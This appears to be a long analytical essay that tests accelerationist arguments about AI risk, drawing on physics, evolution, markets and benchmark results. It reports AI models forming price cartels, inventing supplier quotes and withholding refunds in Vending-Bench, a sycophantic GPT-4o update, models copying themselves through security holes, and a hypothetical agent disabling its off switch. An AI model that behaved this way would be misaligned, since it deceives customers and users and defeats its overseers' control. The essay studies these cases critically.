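The fiercest criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong was about whom Bostrom counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that living people want things that a tally of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This addresses love for particular relatives but not the wish for humanity to continue, which he left for a separate analysis.

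Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, pressed this point, arguing that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view there is little wrong with it. He added that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations, and that working out what one moral view implies is normal in philosophy. Both can be right, since people may care about extinction and still care much less about future generations than about themselves.

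Another commenter noted that the model leaves out the possibility that whoever controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another asked whether only billionaires would get the 1,400 years. Several wanted more attention to slower routes to long life, such as research on ageing or preserving people's bodies after death. Bostrom agreed that progress on these would make a later launch better for people now alive.

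One commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future people by assuming that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people alive today could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

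## Test the claim that evolution and thermodynamics favour good outcomes

Calculations like these need an estimate of the risk. The founders of e/acc think that even without one, people can let technology develop freely and expect it to go well, because physics and evolution already push the universe towards more life and more intelligence. Andreessen also appeals to evolution, but he thinks AI is safe because it didn't evolve.

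### The argument in the 2022 notes

Verdon and bayeslord begin *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. To dissipate energy is to turn energy that could do work into waste heat. As they read England, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has rearranged itself to capture more usable energy and convert it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Living things do this well, and two bacteria do it faster than one, so Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency.

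They then apply the idea to minds and economies. They count intelligence as the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it helps a creature notice patterns that lead to resources. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and call capitalism a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. They think this adaptation needs variety, citing a theorem of Ronald Fisher's, and they object to regulators for reducing it. They also expect conscious machines to beat unconscious "zombies". They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

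### What England's physics shows

*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) calculates the least heat that something must give off when it copies itself. The minimum is higher for things that copy themselves quickly or take a long time to fall apart. England estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times its minimum. He also calculated that an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. The same molecule made of DNA, which is far more durable, would have to release at least 16, so it could not copy itself that fast.

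This minimum is like the least petrol a car needs to climb a hill. It doesn't imply that cars that burn more petrol are more likely to reach the top. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) re-derives England's relation and finds the physics credible, but concludes only that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. England himself was impressed by how little heat the bacterium wasted.

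Even the minimum may not apply to populations in the way people usually assume. It is commonly stated as a rule that making one copy must produce entropy of at least ln(*g*/*δ*), where *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself and *δ* is the rate at which each one falls back into its original ingredients. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extended this to a population of *n* replicators and got a minimum of ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*. That minimum would rise without limit as the population grew, which no real molecule could satisfy. The mistake is to assume that both rates can stay fixed. Most things that die turn into something other than what they grew from, and Kolchinsky argues that no universal law then connects how fast they grow, how fast they decay and how much they dissipate.

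Dissipative adaptation itself comes from later work. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) considered which of two end states matter is more likely to reach when an outside source of energy keeps disturbing it. The likelihood depends on how many microscopic arrangements belong to each state, how easily the matter can get there and back, and how much heat it reliably gives off on the way. If the first two factors are equal, the matter is more likely to reach the state whose formation reliably gives off more heat.

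They illustrate this with a particle that can jump left or right over an energy barrier. An outside force raises and lowers the left barrier and the energy of the left-hand state together. If the barriers start at ten times the typical thermal energy, then by their formula the particle is about 148 times as likely to jump left as right at the best moment in the cycle, and about 27 times as likely averaged over the cycle. Only jumps to the left release heat.

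The word "exponentially" in the notes probably comes from formulas like this one. But Perunov and colleagues arranged their example so that the particle was equally likely to return from either side, and in most real comparisons the other factors differ too. They don't predict that matter will end up wherever average dissipation is greatest, because large fluctuations can cancel the advantage. They also stress that their argument doesn't involve self-replication or natural selection, and call it "quite a mystery" how matter could become better at absorbing energy without these, so the paper doesn't derive evolution as a special case. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes dissipative adaptation as "still somewhat controversial", and points out that a path favoured over its own reversal need not be favoured over an entirely different one.

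The step to intelligence has even less support. In some models of molecular motors, the tiny machines that move things around inside cells, driving the motor harder makes it less efficient. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) uses such cases to argue that real systems seem to operate at intermediate amounts of dissipation. The most helpful paper for e/acc is probably *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020), which argues that structures living on energy that others have mostly used up come under growing pressure to be efficient. That pressure could conceivably reward foresight, but it depends on special conditions, including an energy supply only slightly larger than the structure needs to maintain itself.

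Even if all these steps worked, they would rank futures by the amount of energy captured and used. A forest fire dissipates energy very quickly without any intelligence, and a planet covered in data centres could keep dissipating it for millions of years after humans went extinct.

The claim about zombies has the same problem. England's equations contain terms for heat, entropy and rates, but none for consciousness, so they can't favour a conscious machine over an unconscious one that behaves identically and uses the same energy. Verdon and bayeslord avoid this problem by supposing that consciousness appears automatically once intelligence passes some threshold, which would make a zombie a less intelligent machine. If that were true, conscious machines might well win, but the notes give no evidence for it, and neither does physics.

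### Fisher's theorem

Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies, and variance measures how spread out the fitness values are. According to the theorem, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate set by the part of the variance that offspring inherit. If every type multiplies equally fast, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing.

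Suppose two types of AI start in equal numbers. One does only what people ask and multiplies by 1.2 each round. The other also gathers money and computing power for itself, so it multiplies by 1.5. If fitness is the number each type multiplies by, average fitness starts at 1.35. Each type is 0.15 away from that average, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. When a population multiplies in separate rounds and offspring are exact copies, average fitness rises each round by the variance divided by the average. In the first round it rises by 0.0225 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.017, to 1.367.

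| Rounds | Share of AIs that gather resources for themselves | Average fitness | Variance in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.350 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 56% | 1.367 | 0.0222 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.426 | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.471 | 0.0079 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.497 | 0.0010 |

After ten rounds, the AIs that gather resources for themselves make up about 90% of the population, and average fitness has risen to about 1.47. People could be much worse off by then, or they could be better off. Every number in the table would be the same if the second type multiplied faster because it was more useful to people, so we can't use Fisher's theorem to determine which has happened.

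The last column also shows a problem for e/acc. Verdon and bayeslord want to preserve variety so that society can keep adapting, but selection reduces variety, and almost none is left by the twentieth round. New inventions could restore it, but the theorem doesn't imply that any will appear.

More variance doesn't always help, either. If we add a third type of AI that can't multiply, so that each type starts with a third of the population, the variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.42 and average fitness rises by 0.467 in the first round. But adding the third type first lowers the average to 0.9, so after that round it is 1.367, the same as it would have been without the third type.

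There are better arguments for variety. Farmers who plant several kinds of seed are less likely to lose the whole crop to one disease, and the notes are right that regulators often work from simple models of complicated systems. These are good reasons to let people experiment, but they don't show that whatever spreads fastest will be good for us.

### Hendrycks and the dog breeders

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with e/acc that natural selection is likely to shape AI, and this is why he is worried. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy the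 successful ones, so Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will apply to them.

Hendrycks then argues that selection usually produces selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps something spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for being kind to all cubs would soon die out. In his AI version, one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is profitable, so other companies copy them. Meanwhile, each month without an accident makes human checks look like a waste of money. All this might happen quickly, because a new generation of AI could take minutes instead of decades. Hendrycks calls the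 story speculative and thinks careful design and better institutions could prevent it.

The best-known reply to Hendrycks compares AI to dogs. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decide which dogs reproduce and have often killed the aggressive ones. Developers similarly decide which AI models to release, retrain or abandon. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in a broad sense to show that it applies to AI, then in a narrow sense that excludes deliberate choice to show that it leads to selfishness. They are right that his conclusion needs the narrow sense.

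The comparison is reassuring only if the breeders want safe animals and can recognise them. People have also bred fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army might breed AI to be lethal. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels question whether developers could recognise safe AI. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too, because developers will increasingly have to judge complicated systems by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare but catastrophic failures.

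Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for, whereas a capable AI might, and then behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need to be selfish already before it had any reason to hide its selfishness, so the objection is circular. That is a fair defence against the claim that selection slowly breeds selfishness, but it is less reassuring if ordinary training produces an unwanted goal by accident. The two philosophers say such a case would not be Darwinian, and admit that this would be small consolation in a catastrophe.

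AI models also have more than one breeder. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and that some users will select models for their ability to evade filters or attack others. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central plan either, and that any harm would come from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He may be right about the cause, but that would not prevent the harm.

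Everyone in this dispute agrees that AI would become much more dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing for computing power without human supervision. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, produced parasites and deception without anyone selecting for them, though only inside a sealed environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system whose coding agents rewrite themselves, is closer to dog breeding, because human-made tests largely decide which agents have offspring. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security holes. Boudry expects some AI to escape eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He concedes that trying to wipe out escaped AIs would favour the ones that are hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant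 bacteria. One of his readers pointed out that feral dogs stay friendlier than wolves, so an escaped AI might keep some of its docility, at least for a while.

Neither side of this argument helps e/acc much. Hendrycks argues that leaving AI to undirected competition is dangerous, while Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is fairly safe because people are directing its evolution. An e/acc supporter could answer that firms and their customers provide that direction, but this answer depends on what customers reward, not on physics.

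### From what the universe favours to what is good

Even if physics did favour civilisations that use more and more energy, we would need a reason to think that this was good. A reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. The doctor explains at length, and accurately, how nitrogen moves through soil, but this is not a reason to let her die.

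An e/acc supporter is free to value the spread of intelligence for its own sake, but the claim that the future will be good then depends on that value, not on thermodynamics. Someone with different values can accept all the physics and still reject the claim.

The notes also hint that resistance is pointless, because an adaptive system will eventually outperform a static one. This prediction about who wins is close to what Hendrycks fears, since he expects companies that keep people in charge to lose to companies that don't. The founders of e/acc also campaign as though people can still slow technology down, and people with enough influence to do that may have enough to steer it.

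### Andreessen's opposite use of evolution

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals and people have been "primed by billions of years of evolution" to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive.

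Andreessen finds it reassuring that AI has no part in evolution, which is hard to reconcile with the hope expressed in the e/acc notes that AI will carry evolution forward. He could reply that competition also improves cars and toasters without giving them a will to live.

Andreessen is right that we shouldn't expect AI to share the instincts of animals. *Instrumental succession* similarly criticises people who assume that advanced AI will behave like a living organism. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that AI tends to become submissive and flattering because people select it for usefulness. On this view, the danger is that chatbots will encourage unrealistic beliefs, not that they will try to rule us. This argument is better than Andreessen's because it explains what shapes AI, while his assumes that nothing does.

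A machine can get goals without evolving them. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a technology investor who shared Andreessen's hopes for AI replied with a well-known example. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might turn everything on Earth into paperclips, including us, without hating anyone or being alive.

The example illustrates instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro described in 2008 and Bostrom and others developed. Many different goals are easier to achieve if you keep running, have more resources and can stop others from interfering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the first point as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI that plans well may therefore seek all three, whatever its final goal is.

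Suppose an agent's only aim is to finish a report, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it just writes the report and a 99% chance if it disables the off switch first, so it will disable the switch even though it has no fear of death. Its developers can change this by making the agent count tampering with the switch as worse than losing nine percentage points of success. Instrumental convergence therefore shows that developers have to prevent AI from resisting control, not that AI will resist it. The absence of an evolutionary past isn't enough to prevent resistance.

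Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He distinguishes the goals of animals, which persist in every situation and come with an urge to survive, from the narrow targets of computer programs, which end with the task. He points out that chess computers have become far better than any human and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move would stop someone from unplugging it. Agents that can write code and use the internet have many more options, and people are giving them longer tasks.

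Andreessen complained in 2023 that people worried about AI had no testable hypothesis. Instrumental convergence does suggest one, which is that an agent with a task to finish will sometimes get round a restriction instead of stopping. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite fit this hypothesis. In one, AI systems exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues add that evolution did not produce this behaviour. The behaviour is some evidence against the claim that a machine with no evolutionary past can't have goals, at least if having a goal means continuing to pursue a result when something is in the way. It is much weaker evidence that AI has the goal of surviving or taking control, since an experiment can show that a model is able to copy itself without showing that it would do so in ordinary use.

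## Test the claim that markets will select safe AI

Customers might steer AI towards good outcomes even if physics doesn't. A company that buys an AI agent to keep its accounts will switch to a rival product if the agent invents invoices, deletes files or ignores instructions, and the developer will lose money. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on alignment.

### The case for market discipline

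Andreessen makes the general argument in his 2023 manifesto that when buyers stay away, a seller either learns and changes or leaves the market. This doesn't require sellers to be kind, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that butchers and bakers feed us out of self-interest.

He also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather everything buyers and sellers know about their own circumstances. A hospital might discover within weeks that an AI model misreads scans from its older machines, a fault that a regulator writing the rules two years earlier could hardly have foreseen. Thousands of customers will also test a model in more ways than any agency can.

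Andreessen thinks regulators would weaken this discipline by protecting large firms. To make this argument, he uses a comparison with the "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" of Prohibition that the economist Bruce Yandle first drew in 1983. He expects the Bootleggers of AI, chief executives who want to keep out start-ups and open-source models, to exploit the Baptists' sincere fears, and he thinks the Bootleggers usually win. He points out that the banks considered "too big to fail" in the 2008 financial crisis are now much larger, even though Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with them. He repeated the comparison in July 2023 on the podcast of his firm, a16z (Fortune, 2023), and the firm's *The Precautionary Empire* extends it to advocacy groups.

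This is a good reason to check who gains from a proposed rule, but it doesn't show that AI would be safe without the rule. Even the banking example is unclear, because regulators also made the banks hold more capital against losses, and a larger bank with more capital may be less likely to fail. Andreessen accepts that people's arguments need an answer even when their motives are in question.

### What has to be true for it to work

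Markets would lower the risk of catastrophe from AI if buyers could see the defect, the harm fell on the buyer or the seller, people survived the failure, and courts could make the firm pay. A restaurant that poisons its diners soon loses them because all four conditions hold: the diners know they were ill, they suffer the harm themselves, nearly all of them recover and can eat elsewhere, and they can sue.

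Customers will notice if an agent deletes their files, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent that does every ordinary task well would act differently if it controlled something important.

The harm may also fall on people other than the customer. A terrorist could be fully satisfied with a model that helped him design a virus. Andreessen describes a market as a willing buyer and a willing seller who trade only if both benefit. The economist John Quiggin (2023) objects that this doesn't describe how the internet developed. On much of the web, advertisers pay and readers don't, so a site can do well by pleasing the advertisers. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defends the manifesto by arguing that new technology raises productivity and, in the long run, incomes. That is a good argument about growth, but an economy can grow for decades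 while firms impose risks on people who never bought anything from them.

Buyers also learn from failures, which requires that some buyers survive them. Small accidents could warn them about large ones, but only if the small ones come first and have the same cause.

A firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused. Suppose, as a rough example, that a firm worth $1 trillion can release a model with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 820,000 deaths, or about $8 trillion at $10 million per life. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it gains on average if it expects the release to earn more than that. Stricter liability, which Buterin favours, would help with smaller harms but couldn't take more from the firm than it has. Its managers would die too, which should make them more careful than this calculation implies.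 But one in 10,000 is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads, a risk people accept for much smaller rewards than a stake in a trillion-dollar company.

### Models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win customers, votes or attention. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch, a god who demanded child sacrifice, stands for competition that makes everyone give up what they value to avoid falling behind.

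El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stick to the facts. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and had GPT-4o check the results for falsehoods and other harms.

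The table gives the text-feedback results. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Type of falsehood | Share of messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
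| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the figure in its source article was at least 78. Llama's posts became more accurate but encouraged unsafe behaviour more often, in 1.37% of cases, up from 0.98%.

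Llama's sales result is weaker than it looks. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. These rates are averages of three checks by GPT-4o, which flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. Nearly all the difference comes from one check. The abstract pairs the 14% with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that figure comes from a different training run and is actually the number of percentage points by which that model's win rate exceeded 50%.

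El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of by life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric again became more common, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four training runs. Competition can therefore make a model less honest, but how much depends on the audience judging it.

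Human judges were about as easy to persuade as simulated ones. People comparing Llama's sales pitches preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. But they saw only the text. One trained model invented a silicone case for a sports watch when the listing didn't mention silicone. A real customer who received a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, but the experiment had no returns, reviews or repeat purchases. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

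Shoppers can correct lies about watch cases more easily than voters can correct lies about a candidate, because a voter who believes a false claim may never find out it was false, and everybody has to live with the election result. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, the company's system rejected the job. This supports the market argument, because a private firm gave up some business to avoid a harm that would fall mostly on others, though it may also have feared bad publicity or new laws. They found no such block on training for sales or social media.

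### Models that run vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, an AI agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. Its score is the money it has at the end. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

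In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when it played alone. Against rivals in the Arena, it formed a price-fixing cartel, according to Futurism. Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented quotes from other suppliers to get better deals and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers asked for. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nothing questionable except join price cartels. It gave suppliers true figures, refunded everybody, and made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7.

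Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) complicates this encouraging result. It reports that Anthropic's next model earned less than Opus 4.7, with no deception or grabs for power and fewer cartels. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, reports that Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, was the only agent to propose price-fixing across five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 always refused them, yet Fable 5 finished behind both. An owner who cared only about profit would have preferred GPT-5.5 to the less honest Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, but also Opus 4.7 to the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

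The Japanese technology site TechFeed relayed a July report under the headline that Claude Opus 5 had colluded with rivals to win. The headline conflates two tests. Opus 5 set the record of about $11,182 in a test it played alone. In the Arena, where it competed against other models, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

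These results count against the manifesto's claim that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", because the agents fixed prices with no regulator to protect them. Human firms also fix prices, which is why most countries have competition laws. The results don't show that cheating is generally profitable. Andon Labs judged the agents only by their bank balance, while a real owner would also worry about lawsuits and angry customers.

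The kind of misconduct that survived is more troubling for the market argument. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* links the model's choice of tactics to how hard they were to detect, since quiet price-fixing and mild deception are less obvious than fraud. If developers and customers remove only the faults they can see, the product may keep the ones that are hard to detect.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

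In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users. The model praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It also encouraged users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

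OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

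The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend while complaints spread in public. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the release began. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, writing on April 30, called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists. Willison (2025) also quoted OpenAI's admission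 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let problems of this kind block a launch, even when users seem happy.

Andreessen could reasonably call this a success. No regulator would have noticed the problem, investigated it and ordered a fix in five days. OpenAI acted because it wanted people to like and trust its product, and it changed its procedures afterwards without any new law.

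But the customers' approval had also helped cause the problem. The trial was a small market in which users compared two products and favoured the flattering one. Public criticism corrected the mistake because the flattery was easy to spot in a screenshot, the harm fell mainly on users, and OpenAI still had the old version ready to restore. Users would also give good ratings to an AI system that had learned to hide its faults from them, and they would have no screenshots of those faults to post.

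### Ozone and solar panels

Buterin's objection that profit alone won't choose the right technologies applies even when buyers get what they want. In *My techno-optimism* he agrees that new technology often repairs damage done by older technology, but says this doesn't happen automatically. His examples include the ozone layer, solar panels and the air in Chinese cities. In 2014 the smog there was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more, and by 2020 the air often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities.

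His best example is the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light. For decades manufacturers used chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. The products worked well, so buyers had no reason to complain, but the CFCs damaged the ozone layer. One shopper who paid extra for a safer spray can would have made almost no difference. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it.

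DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits and stood to profit from selling substitutes. That made it a Bootlegger in Andreessen's terms, yet the treaty worked. Firms also did much of the work of replacing the old chemicals, because government restrictions had made it profitable.

Solar power is a less clear case. Buterin credits deliberate effort for its falling price, but a defender of markets could answer that competition among manufacturers lowered the price, and that panels now sell because they produce cheap electricity. Both explanations are probably right, since public money created customers when panels were too expensive for most people, and competition then made them cheaper.

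Andreessen has a counterexample in nuclear power. In his manifesto, he recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and he blames bad ideas for having "effectively outlawed" them. If he is right, deliberate public choices kept a clean technology off the market for decades. That is a serious objection to assuming that governments choose well, but it doesn't support the claim that firms will avoid harming third parties when nobody makes them. Andreessen himself doesn't leave everything to firms, since he wants governments to work with them on using AI for defence.

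### Losing control without an accident

Competition could also lead to catastrophe even if every product worked as its buyer wished. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, they argue, organisations that keep relying on humans will lose to those that don't.

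Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Its competitors copy it, and soon no bank can afford human loan officers. Governments then use AI to write the banking rules because human officials can't keep up. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, and no AI disobeys anyone. But people may eventually no longer understand the system well enough to change it, and it could keep running without their consent. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect these losses to reinforce one another, since firms that don't need workers can use their wealth to influence governments that don't need taxpayers. A permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even if it happened too gradually to date.

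Andreessen's manifesto contains a possible reply, the principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is better than you at everything gains by leaving some work to you, because they can make better use of their time on something else. Andreessen concludes that a free market will keep employment high however good the technology gets.

The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it doesn't set a minimum wage. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or answer 100 letters in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer four letters. The person is relatively better at letters, so it makes sense for them to answer letters. But the AI could answer four letters in one twenty-fifth of an hour. If an hour of the AI's time costs $50, nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour. If the AI's price falls to $1 an hour, the limit falls to 4 cents.

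Andreessen would answer that prices would fall as well. He argues in his essay on AI that if machines replaced all human labour, goods would cost almost nothing and people would be fantastically well off. Prices might fall that far for goods made mostly from labour and software, but food also needs land and energy, which the owners of AI systems would want for other purposes. People with no useful work would then depend on shares, savings or public payments.

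They might live very well on these. The manifesto accepts a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, but it rejects a universal basic income because it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". That objection is close to Buterin's fear that humans will become pets, and to Kulveit and his co-authors' concern about people's influence as well as their income.

A better reply is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could warn voters that people were losing control and help them agree on a remedy. On its own, the bank in the example couldn't safely go back to human loan officers, but a law could require every bank to keep some, much as the Montreal Protocol bound every producer of CFCs. The reply therefore depends on people using governments to restrain competition while governments still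 need people.

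## Test the claim that many AI systems will hold each other in check

Laws that bind every firm work only while people can still enforce them. Many accelerationists count on a further safeguard, which is that an AI system trying to take over would face many others about as strong as itself (the balance premise).

### Who relies on balance

Verdon and bayeslord wanted many firms and small states to compete, and Verdon has since made a similar case about AI. In 2026 he debated Buterin on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z crypto. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Verdon argued that broad technological acceleration is the best remedy for monopoly, while Buterin wanted people to build defensive, decentralised infrastructure.

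The investor Balaji Srinivasan popularised the name "polytheistic AI" for a future in which different countries and communities have their own powerful AI systems and none dominates. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that the "doomers" had been wrong to expect one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. He pointed out that the leading models had similar scores and that their makers kept overtaking one another.

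Buterin said in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that any political theory based on the world before superintelligence would favour many AIs in many hands over one giant AI that everyone has to hope turns out well. He doubts that those theories still apply once AI is far more capable than people.

A balance among AI systems protects people only if no system gets far ahead and the others oppose a dangerous system rather than join it. The similar scores Sacks pointed to are good evidence that no system had got far ahead by August 2025, but they provide almost no evidence about what closely matched systems would do if one turned dangerous.

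### How a small lead can grow

Buterin's doubt is about how AI capabilities will grow. Suppose two AI systems have capabilities of 1 and 0.9, on some scale of how much each can do. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the stronger one stays 1.11 times as capable as the weaker one. After three doublings, for example, their capabilities are 8 and 7.2.

Now suppose that a more capable AI is also better at AI research, so that each system grows at a rate equal to the square of its capability (*x*′ = *x*²). A system with twice the capability then improves four times as fast. One that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀ ÷ (1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*, which gives these figures:

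| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 12.1 |

The unit of time could be anything. If it is ten years, the leader takes nine years to go from 1 to 10 and then about eleven months to go from 10 to 100, while the follower less than doubles.

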